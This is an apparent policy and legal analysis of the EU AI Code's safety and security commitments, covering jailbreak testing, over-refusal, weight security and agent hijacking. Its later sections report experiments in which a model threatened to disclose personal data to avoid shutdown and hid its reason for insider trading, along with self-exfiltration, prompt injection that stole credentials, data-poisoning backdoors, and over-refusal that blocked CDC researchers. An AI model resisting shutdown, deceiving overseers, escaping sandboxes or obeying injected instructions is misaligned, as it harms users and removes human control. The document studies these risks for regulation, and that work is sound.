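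To find out how much a safeguard reduces risk, testers also have to measure the model without it. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams get access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The Model Report compares the risk when mitigations are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. Suppose the unprotected model answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions in useful detail, and the protected model answers two of them under attack. Nearly all of the protection then comes from the safeguards, and the provider's decision to release the model depends on them.

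None of this requires an unbreakable safeguard. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested.

### How well safeguards have held

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed tests of a misuse safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two programs, called classifiers, sort conversations into harmful and harmless. The first uses very little compute. It reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to the second, which is more accurate. The system combines both scores to decide whether to block the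 answer.

Testers in a bounty programme tried to find a universal jailbreak for eight dangerous questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no technique that worked on all eight questions, but they did find one "high-risk vulnerability", a technique that worked on more than five. Finding it took 30 hours.

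The previous generation of the system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate almost four times as high. But a single vulnerability is too few to measure the new system's rate well. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. The new system is probably better, but this count alone does not establish that.

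Test results also depend on who does the testing. For an intermediate version of the system, the bounty programme likewise produced no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A test that finds no universal jailbreak therefore shows only how hard the system is to break for the people who tested it. This is a good reason for the Code's rule that evaluators must match the skills of the attackers in the provider's scenarios.

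Cunningham and colleagues tested their own company's safeguards. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared four companies' models under identical conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

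| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all fields; $24 for cyber alone |

All four developers signed the Code, which commits them to sufficiently robust safeguards, yet the cost of defeating those safeguards differed more than a hundredfold. The Code sets no numerical threshold for judging which of them fell short, but its first recital recognises that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. FAR.AI reports that other developers already had working defences against every weakness it found. A provider without those defences would struggle to argue that its own were state of the art.

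FAR.AI cautions that doing well in its ranking does not show that a model is safe. The headline costs assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, about ten times as many techniques succeeded when the attacker had expertise. An attacker whom one model refuses can also try another, so strong safeguards at two companies protect the public less if a comparable model elsewhere is easy to jailbreak.

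Safeguards have nevertheless improved. The UK institute needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies also found that a model's general capability predicted little about its resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that developers have to build resistance deliberately. In May 2026, The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the team had got past the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The team members are specialists, so a novice might take far longer or give up. But six hours is not much for a determined and skilled group, so a provider that relies on its safeguards also needs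 a way to detect attempts to bypass them.

### Long tasks made of harmless steps

Most of this evidence is about models answering questions. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that content filters, refusals and robustness testing work best when the misuse is a single harmful request. They expect these safeguards to be far less effective when an AI agent carries out a long task with several tools, or works with other agents.

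Suppose a fraudster asks an agent to list local charities, then to write a warm letter to past donors and build a donation page. A real charity might ask for all of this, so there is no good reason for a filter that checks each request separately to block any of them. The harm is visible only from the whole task and where the money goes. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar case in which an attacker controls a personal adviser that offers sensible tips in each conversation but gradually steers the user's choices.

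They see a similar weakness in the Code's measures against unintended behaviour. A provider can retrain a model that takes one harmful action in response to a request, but it is much harder to correct an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy while pursuing a complicated goal. An overseer who checks one step at a time may miss the problem, whether or not anyone intended it.

Gardhouse and colleagues think staged access is more promising, because it can keep malicious people away from the most capable agents until there is evidence of safe use. But once a customer has access, staging gives the provider no control over how the customer builds the model into an agent or what the agent does. Independent evaluations do not fill this gap, because they take place at intervals and this kind of misuse develops over time.

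The criticism applies more to the Code's examples than to its requirement. Measure 5.1 does not limit monitoring to single messages, so a provider could review everything an account has done in a week. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built already evaluate an answer in the context of the conversation. The Code's examples also include incident monitoring for agents. But Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the Code offers little concrete guidance on safeguards for long tasks. Longer monitoring also has a drawback, since a provider has to keep and examine more of what its honest customers do.

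### The cost to legitimate researchers

A safeguard can fail by blocking people it should allow. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak.

Recital (f) of the Code counts targeted methods as progress in AI safety, such as reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It also acknowledges that these methods take more technical effort than blunter ones. But this appears only in a recital, and Commitment 5 sets no limit on how many harmless requests a provider may refuse. A provider that blocked all requests about virology might still satisfy Measure 5.1, with lost customers as the only consequence.

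Evaluators therefore need to measure wrong refusals as well as wrong answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol looks permissive in this test, although it withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The two results are compatible, because a safeguard may be hard to break and still allow requests that a biosecurity expert would block. SecureBio tested the model before release, so the final safeguards may have been different.

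Nearly all biologists are honest, so even a 1% error rate on safe prompts can produce far more mistaken refusals than correct ones. To use an invented figure, suppose one in 10,000 biology prompts is high-risk, and suppose every error on a safe prompt is a refusal. Among a million prompts, the model would refuse 66 of the 100 high-risk ones and about 10,000 of the safe ones. More than 99% of its refusals would affect people with legitimate questions. Making the model stricter to catch the remaining 34 high-risk prompts would probably make it refuse many more safe ones too.

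Better classifiers can ease this trade-off. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested would have refused 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic over a month, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. It also cost 3.5% as much to run as the previous generation. But the overall refusal rate does not show how often the filter blocks virologists, because most traffic has nothing to do with biology.

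Providers can also vet users before relaxing a model's restrictions, as Anthropic does for its less restricted Mythos models. The provider tries to find out who the users are and what they want, so their intent again affects what the model may do for them. Vetting works better for a national laboratory than for a student or a small company with no reputation to show.

Weak safeguards can also cause honest users to lose access to a model. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic fixed the problem and restored the model to users worldwide on 1 July.

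### When the weights are public

Most of these measures depend on the provider controlling access to the model. Filters usually run on the provider's servers, and the provider can vet customers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights avoids these controls and can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

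Removing harmful material from the training data remains more effective than the other measures after a model's weights are released, because the model cannot simply repeat facts it never learned. But someone who has the removed material can still train the model on it. A provider can update a filter on its own servers within hours of discovering a jailbreak, but it cannot fix copies of the model that others already have.

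The drafting plan in the Code's third draft noted that commitments might need adapting for providers that release weights freely, because those providers have different tools for reducing risk. The final Code has no separate list of safety mitigations for such models, but Measure 5.1 requires every provider to take its release strategy into account. For a provider that intends to publish weights, this should mean assuming that somebody will remove the model's refusals and asking whether the risk would still be acceptable. If it would not, the provider has to keep the weights private or make the model less dangerous before release.

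This test can obscure a benefit of publishing weights. A virologist whose requests a commercial chatbot keeps refusing could use an open model instead, without any company's permission. An attacker could do the same, and anyone who stole a private model's weights could also use that model without permission.

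## Security mitigations: protecting the model from theft, leaks and unauthorised access

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a provider must secure its models, and the buildings and computers that house them, throughout each model's life. The aim is to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft at an acceptable level.

The Code doesn't define unauthorised release, unauthorised access or model theft, but typical cases are easy to tell apart. An employee who puts the weights on a public website without permission, whether on purpose or by mistake, has made an unauthorised release. An intruder who breaks into the company's servers and runs an unreleased model there has gained unauthorised access, even without copying anything. Someone who copies the weights to their own computers has stolen the model.

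### Why stolen weights matter to the public

A company would protect its weights anyway, because they are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why the public also has an interest in protecting them. It cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on computation to train GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). A thief could therefore generate a million words for under $7, without the data, research or computers used to train the model.

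A thief who has a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and notes that a thief might infer it from the weights. The provider's filters and account bans don't apply to a stolen copy, just as they don't apply to published weights.

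A leak is irreversible. RAND knew of one clear case of a leading model leaking permanently and a second, debatable case. It cites reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

In distillation, a customer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities. RAND includes this "mimicry" in its study of theft. It is less clear whether Commitment 6 covers it, because the customer may have a valid account and never touches the weights. If "model theft" means taking the weights, distillation falls outside the commitment. The provider would still have to consider it as a source of systemic risk if the new model could be dangerous.

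### The attackers a provider must plan for

Measure 6.1 requires each provider to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security is intended to withstand. These must include non-state external attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The provider must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attackers in the Code's glossary. Their operation:

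- is roughly comparable to the work of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals,
- lasts several months and costs up to €1 million, and
- starts with major infrastructure for cyber-attacks, but without any access to the company.

If ten professionals cost €12,000 each per month, six months of their work would use €720,000 of a €1 million budget. The remaining €280,000 would not cover the $500,000 that RAND gives as an example of a possible price for a single flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. However, the budget is only for this operation, and attackers with major infrastructure may already own such tools from earlier attacks. Comparing the budget with the full price of an attack would therefore underestimate these attackers.

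The profile doesn't specify how reliably the provider has to stop these attackers. As with jailbreaks, the number of attempts matters. If each operation has a 5% chance of success and 20 independent groups try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A useful Security Goal would therefore also include an estimate of how many groups are likely to try.

The profile may also become outdated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. The glossary compares operations with the work of ten professionals but doesn't specify which tools the professionals have. If they work without AI, two criminals with good AI agents might already match them. If they have AI agents too, the minimum rises as the agents improve. The second reading fits the Code's purpose better because it keeps defences in line with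 the attacks the provider will face.

States are the most important omission from the minimum. A foreign intelligence service can employ far more than ten people and spend far more than €1 million, but Commitment 6 does not name states. It can cover them only as "other expected threat actors", which leaves open when a provider should expect them.

Two parts of the Code suggest that a provider cannot leave states out of its security goal. First, the goal has to reflect the model's capabilities, and a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software would be an obvious target for an intelligence service. Second, Commitment 6 requires the risk from theft to be acceptable, so security that stops only criminals is not enough if theft by a state would create an unacceptable systemic risk. Measure 1.1, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the provider's framework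 to describe the security mitigations it would need at each risk tier, so the provider could make protection against states a condition of reaching a higher tier.

Companies may be unable to fulfil a general duty to protect their models against states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet protect a model against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to make such protection part of the minimum for every model. But if a provider's own assessment shows that a state would want its model and could cause a catastrophe with it, the Code still requires the provider to reduce the risk in some other way or not to proceed.

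### RAND's security levels and the change from the third draft

*Securing AI Model Weights* gives developers and governments a common vocabulary for discussing model security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways an attacker could try to get a company's model weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | An example of the added protection |
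|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Employees log in with a password and a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | The company keeps weights on servers only, never on employees' devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
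| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Except when in production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network |

The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers reduce the chance of success to 1% and four to 0.01%. But this calculation works only if the layers share no weakness, such as an administrator's account that opens all of them.

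The third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, asked providers to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", and higher goals such as SL4 or SL5 where its detailed measures specified them. The draft also required state-of-the-art protection, whereas the final text requires an "adequate level". The final Code names no RAND level and mentions RAND's study only as an example of guidance that a provider can compare its security with in its Model Report.

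The final Code leaves out SL3 but still requires, at a minimum, protection against professional criminals and insiders, much the same attackers as SL3 covers. Leaving it out was reasonable because RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts disagreed about the details of SL3 and even more about SL4 and SL5. By describing the attackers instead, the Code gives the AI Office a requirement it can enforce without making an outside study part of the rules.

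The final text dropped the explicit expectation that providers would go further. Sample frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show the effect. The earlier template, *safety security framework*, made SL3 the minimum and required more for models that posed greater risks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which follows the final Code, drops this general minimum and keeps SL3 only as an illustration for one risk tier. A model reaches that tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. METR points out that the Code does not prescribe this tier or its mitigations.

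The third draft protected model weights and "associated assets", including training data, training code and algorithmic insights (techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to train). The final commitment covers the models and their physical infrastructure, so stealing a training technique without any weights is probably not "model theft".

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who obtained two years' worth of such improvements could therefore reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computation. They would still have to train a model, whereas someone who stole the weights could use one immediately, so it makes sense to protect the weights first.

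Algorithmic insights are also much harder to protect. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. An employee can give it away in a conversation at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that strong protection would require restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and perhaps government help. The drafters may have narrowed the commitment because of such burdens, although the final Code doesn't explain the change. Some of the required measures, such as secure networks, will protect insights anyway.

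### The measures in Appendix 4

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Code's cybersecurity demands as extensive. Most of the detail is in Appendix 4, which pairs each objective with measures for achieving it. The table gives one pair from each of the appendix's five parts.

| Part | Objective | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Prevent unauthorised access to the network | Multi-factor authentication |
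| 4.2 Unreleased weights | Prevent anyone from reading the weights in storage or transport without permission | Encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | Reduce the risk that weights leave through the software that uses them | A limit on how fast an interface can send out data |
| 4.4 Insiders | Prevent people from seeking a job in order to steal weights | Background checks |
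| 4.5 Assurance | Find gaps in the defences | Frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems |

If a provider's buildings or computers make a listed measure unsuitable, it may use another measure that achieves the same objective. The provider must justify the substitution in its Model Report.

Weights count as "unreleased" if nobody can download them, even if millions of people use the model through a chatbot. A provider first has to know where all the copies are, so Appendix 4.2 requires a secure register of every device and location that stores them. If a researcher leaves a second copy on an ordinary server, attackers may be able to steal it without getting into the well-guarded data centre. RAND lists such additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers reach weights.

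Encryption protects a model's weights only while they are not in use. The computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls that computer could then read them. Confidential computing reduces this danger by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. Appendix 4.2 requires confidential computing "as appropriate". RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but thought it was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

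Appendix 4.3 covers the programs and people that need the weights for legitimate work. A security team, automated checks or both must examine these programs for flaws, and the provider must review who has access at least every six months. The provider must also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through hardened software, but the Code gives no figure. How far to reduce this number was one of the main disputes among RAND's experts. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impossible.

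Limiting output speed slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. If the weights occupy two terabytes and an interface can send at most one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, during which the security team could notice. A chatbot's written answers are tiny by comparison, so a single interface could serve many customers within the limit. But an attacker who controlled ten such interfaces would need only 2.3 days, and a busy service may have far more than ten. This may help to explain why some of the experts called these limits incredibly useful while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

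Appendix 4 doesn't match any single RAND level. It includes confidential computing and tests of employees' integrity, which RAND introduces only at SL4. But it omits some SL3 measures, such as two independent layers of security and checks on suppliers' security. A provider could therefore implement every listed measure and still fall short of SL3. It could also fall short of the Code, depending on its Security Goal, because Measure 6.2 requires whatever is appropriate to meet that goal, not just the listed measures.

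### When the security duty does not apply

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For other models, the duty ends when their weights become publicly available or the provider securely deletes them.

The exemption is based on the assumption that nobody gains much by stealing a model when a better one is free. That reasoning is weaker for other kinds of unauthorised access. An intruder might change a model that hospitals rely on, and a better open model would not protect the patients. Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity, contains no such exemption, so a provider would be unwise to assume that it has no security duty for an exempt model.

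The Code also doesn't explain how to compare two models that are good at different things. A private model might be worse than an open one at mathematics and programming but much better at virology. On a simple average it could count as inferior, even though a bioterrorist would have good reason to steal it. The Code's recitals call for an interpretation focused on systemic risk, which supports comparing the models on each dangerous capability and applying the exemption only if the private model is weaker on all of them.

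This example shows how one company's decision affects the others. Suppose three companies each have a private model with systemic risk, one score adequately measures every relevant capability, and no downloadable model scores above 50. One of the companies, Company A, then publishes its model's weights.

| Model | Score | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's | 70 | Safety and security duties | Safety duties only, because the weights are public |
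| Company B's | 60 | Safety and security duties | Safety duties only, because a better model is available for download |
| Company C's | 80 | Safety and security duties | Safety and security duties |

Company A no longer has to guard its copies, but the rest of the Code still applies. Before publishing the model, it had to conclude that the risk would be acceptable even if people removed the model's refusals. It must keep monitoring the model, reassessing the risk and reporting serious incidents. If it later trains a version that scores 75 and keeps the weights private, the security duty applies to that version, because the Code's comparison is between individual versions of a model.

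These remaining duties become harder to carry out because the provider no longer controls the copies. The NTIA, a US government agency, notes in a report on open-weight models that very large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal requests to remove them have a better chance of succeeding. Smaller models are more likely to run elsewhere, where such requests can't reach them.

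One might object that these rules reward the riskier choice. A company has to pay for guards, encryption and red-teaming if it keeps its weights private, but not if it gives them to everyone, including criminals and hostile states. In the example, company A also spares a competitor the same costs.

The main reply is that the security duty serves to keep the weights under the provider's control, which publication deliberately gives up. As RAND puts it, there is no value in securing particular copies of a publicly available model. Publishing also spares company A less security work than the objection suggests, because the duty applies throughout development. The company needed secure systems until the day of publication and will need them again for its next leading model.

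This reply depends on the provider assessing risks honestly before publication, since it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company with lax criteria could publish a dangerous model and also avoid the cost of protecting it. Requiring the company to guard copies that everyone already has would not help. It would be better for the AI Office to examine the decision to publish especially closely, because the provider cannot reverse it.

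The duty to protect a model ends once its weights are publicly available for download, and the Code doesn't specify who has to make them available. If a thief posted company C's weights online, the duty to protect that model would lapse, and companies with weaker models could then claim the exemption. This follows from the same logic, since the stolen model would be available to everyone, but it means that one company's failure could lower the standard for the others.

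### What is known about providers' security

Companies have published few precise statements about which attackers they can withstand. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its "ASL-3" standard for the first time, which includes security measures to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this standard but could not rule it out. It also expected its first implementation to have faults. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

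This stated aim matches the Code's minimum for non-state actors. It does not show that the measures would work or how the company would deal with state actors.

One outside speaker was less confident about the industry as a whole. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, but acknowledged that nobody had said so publicly. If the guess was right, many developers had not yet reached the level that the Code's third draft would have required.

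*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's brief description of SL5, the highest security level, into requirements for data centres. It is a proposed standard, so it doesn't show that any company has reached that level.

The AI Office can learn more, because each Model Report must contain the Security Goal, all the security mitigations and an explanation of how they meet the goal. The published summary may leave out details that would help an attacker. This is reasonable, since attackers could use a list of a company's defences to find the gaps in them, but it means outsiders can't check whether the company's claims are true.

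Independent reviews could fill this gap, but the Code's requirement for them is weak. The Code requires outside evaluators for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, with limited exceptions, but Appendix 4.5 requires independent validation of security only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The provider is the first to judge whether it is, so a company with a large security team could rely on its own staff to decide that its defences work. If it commissions an outside review, it must include any available report in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

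## Risks that are both: models as insiders, hijacked agents and tampered training data

Most of the attackers that Commitment 6 of the Code covers are people, but a provider must also protect its models' weights from the models themselves. A model that copies its own weights out of secure storage (self-exfiltration) does what a thief would do, though perhaps nobody wanted it to. Safety and security also overlap when an outsider hijacks someone else's AI agent, and when someone tampers with a model's training data.

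| Case | Who intends harm? | What needs protecting? | Which part of the Code applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies its own weights out of secure storage | Perhaps nobody | The weights, and the public if the model escapes | Commitment 6 for the escape, Commitment 5 for the tendency to try |
| An outsider hijacks a customer's agent | The outsider | The customer, and anyone else the agent can harm | Commitment 5, if the risk is systemic |
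| An outsider hijacks an agent inside an AI company | The outsider | The weights | Commitment 6 |
| Someone tampers with training data | A person the provider may never identify | The model, and later its users | Commitments 3, 5 and 6 |

The Code doesn't mention hijacked agents, so the two entries about them are an interpretation.

### Models as insiders

The Code's glossary (Samwald et al.) defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to an organisation's sensitive resources. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies inside the company, and model self-exfiltration. The definition also covers accidental leakage of a model, even though it isn't hostile.

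Because the Security Goal covers insiders, a provider must plan for threats from its own models as well as its staff. The Code profiles outside attackers but not models as attackers, though the goal has to reflect the models' capabilities. Defences against a model therefore have to improve as the model does, since a more capable model may escape a sandbox that contained an earlier one.

Appendix 4.4 sets out four measures against insiders:

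- background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights,
- training for staff in recognising and reporting insider threats,
- sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, and
- checks of training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage.

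A model that tries to escape because it pursues a goal its developers didn't want is misaligned, but the sandbox that stops it is a security mitigation. The sandbox doesn't make the model less inclined to escape, so the same tendency could cause harm once a customer gives the model internet access. Changing that tendency falls under Commitment 5, on safety, whose optional examples include defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations.

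Companies have decades of experience with human insiders, and Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, ask how much of that experience applies to AI. Martin once ran the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". A model has no criminal record or employment history to check. The closest equivalents to these checks are testing its honesty and reviewing documents about how its developer made it.

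Martin and Mercer also warn of "privilege creep". Employees tend to accumulate access rights when they change jobs and nobody cancels the old ones. An AI system might accumulate access similarly, for example by persuading a manager that it needs more to finish its work. The six-monthly access review under Appendix 4.3 covers software as well as people, so it could catch some of these cases.

### Whether a model can intend harm

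Under the definition by intent, as Lin and colleagues state it, only a person can turn a failure into a security matter, and misaligned objectives are a safety matter. If a model cannot be "hostile", the word used in the Code's glossary, self-exfiltration might seem to fall outside the Code's definition of an insider threat.

In experiments, models have behaved in ways that look hostile. In one that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Anthropic gave Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that managers planned to shut Claude down. Claude reasoned that it could not pursue its goal offline, and threatened to disclose personal information unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. In another experiment, a model traded on an inside tip and hid its reason for the trade from its manager.

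Martin and Mercer doubt that the second case involved intent comparable to a person's. The prompts indicated that management disapproved of insider trading. Most people would infer that they should not do it, but the model did not make that inference and pursued its stated goal of making money. This explains the trade better than the concealment, which is harder to attribute to a missed hint. Martin and Mercer allow that intent in a model could mean what its instructions tell it to do, what its goal implicitly requires, or behaviour that emerges without either.

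This question doesn't have to be settled to apply the Code. The Code's definition of insider threats lists self-exfiltration as an example, so a provider can't exclude it by arguing that the model meant no harm. A separate glossary entry defines the exfiltration of weights, without reference to intent, as an event in which the model or an unauthorised actor accesses or moves weights or associated assets from secure storage. The required sandbox also works the same way whatever the reason for an exfiltration attempt.

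Knowing a model's intent can help predict what it will do next. A model that has misread an instruction may stop when it meets an obstacle, while one that is pursuing a goal may look for a way around it and conceal what it did. Evaluators can test for persistence and concealment without deciding whether the model has intentions. The Code lists the relevant properties among its sources of systemic risk, including the capability to evade human oversight and harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals.

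A human's intent can still matter after a model escapes, because it affects what the provider has to fix. Martin and Mercer treat deliberateness and outside influence as separate characteristics of an insider, since an insider may act alone or under somebody else's direction. The sandbox is the right precaution in both cases. If a model copied its weights because of its own unwanted goal, the provider would have to retrain or restrict it. If an intruder had instructed it to do so, the provider would also have to find out how the intruder got in.

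### Hijacked agents

An AI agent reads material that its user did not write, such as web pages, emails and shared documents. An attacker can put instructions in that material. If the model treats those instructions as its user's, the attacker can direct the agent to do anything it is allowed to do. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

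A prompt injection attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or an account with the provider. The customer is a victim, unlike a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot. Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as a security problem because the attack is deliberate. But they point out that a safety flaw can make the attack easier, since a model that accepts its input too readily is easier to manipulate.

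The measures in Appendix 4 suggest that hijacking falls outside Commitment 6, although one could argue that an attacker who controls an agent has unauthorised access to the model behind it. The measures protect weights, networks and buildings, and none of them would stop a model from following an instruction on a web page.

Article 15(5) of the Act fits hijacking much better, because a hijacker is an unauthorised third party who alters what a system does. However, the provision binds only providers of high-risk AI systems, and not before December 2027. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing rules for systems and models cover agents, although the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

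More agents may count as high-risk than their developers expect. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose AI system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials present such uses as feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this rule, a company that advertises that its agent can do any office job, including recruitment, would find it hard to avoid the requirements of Article 15.

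Gardhouse and colleagues also object that the list of attacks in Article 15(5) fits agents poorly because it covers tampering at particular points rather than a long series of harmless-looking actions. This is a smaller problem than the delay, since the list is not exhaustive and the general requirement is broad. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats three dangers as relevant to Article 15: hijacking through outside content, a fault in one tool spreading through everything the agent does, and an agent causing harm using only the permissions it legitimately has.

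Commitment 5 fills part of the gap for model providers. The Code mentions jailbreaks and fine-tuning only as examples of the attacks that safety mitigations must withstand. Training a model to ignore commands in the documents it reads would change its behaviour in the interests of safety. The Commission also points to the Code's example of techniques for safe ecosystems of agents, such as specialised communication protocols.

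Commitment 5 applies only to systemic risks. An attacker who steals one person's password through an agent commits a crime but doesn't create a systemic risk. The risk can become systemic when many agents share a model. Suppose two million agents read a popular web page that contains hidden instructions, and the instructions work on one agent in 1,000. The attacker then controls 2,000 agents, some of which may have access to hospital or bank systems. If the attacker can use these agents together in a large and sophisticated attack, the provider should consider this scenario under the specified risk of cyber offence.

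A hijacked agent can do more damage if its model is more advanced, even though weaker models are just as easy to hijack, perhaps easier. For example, an agent that can find unknown flaws in software gives the attacker an ability that a weak agent lacks. A provider might still argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, but the better reading is that providers must assess hijacking where advanced capabilities would make its consequences systemic.

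Even a diligent model provider can't prevent all of this, because the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, since the model may not follow it. If an agent only needs to read files, the developer should connect it to an interface that cannot delete them. The model provider may know nothing about these connections. It can offer other companies tools to reduce the risk, which is another example in Measure 5.1, but it can't make them use the tools.

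The duties of companies that use agents are weaker still. Under Article 26(1), a company that uses a high-risk system must take measures to ensure that it follows the system's instructions for use. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that this does not require the company to anticipate hijacking. They believe that model providers have far more leverage because providers decide which capabilities to release and to whom. This is convincing as to how often hijackings succeed, but the agent's developer and user have more control over how much harm follows. The claim that no duty covers hijacking is therefore wrong for systemic risks but largely right, under the AI Act, for smaller attacks on agents that are not high-risk.

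The legal position is clearer if the agent works inside an AI company. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that attackers could hijack such agents to steal models and code, which would in effect make the agents "trusted insiders". Commitment 6 applies because the aim of the attack is theft and the glossary's definition of insider threats includes AI systems with access to sensitive resources. It applies even though attackers would use the same method against an ordinary customer.

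### Tampered training data

An attacker who can alter a model's training data may be able to alter the model, and the result can look like an ordinary fault. For example, a model might repeatedly leave a security check out of one kind of program. The model's developers could not tell from the program alone whether the model had learned this from careless programmers or from examples somebody had planted.

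The most troublesome changes appear only in rare circumstances. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave differently after a certain date, and some deception survived later alignment training. If a hidden behaviour appeared in response to one request in 100,000, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen requests would have only about a 10% chance of triggering it. Accidental faults can also be rare, but an attacker can choose circumstances that testers are unlikely to try. Providers may also find the problem by examining the training data.

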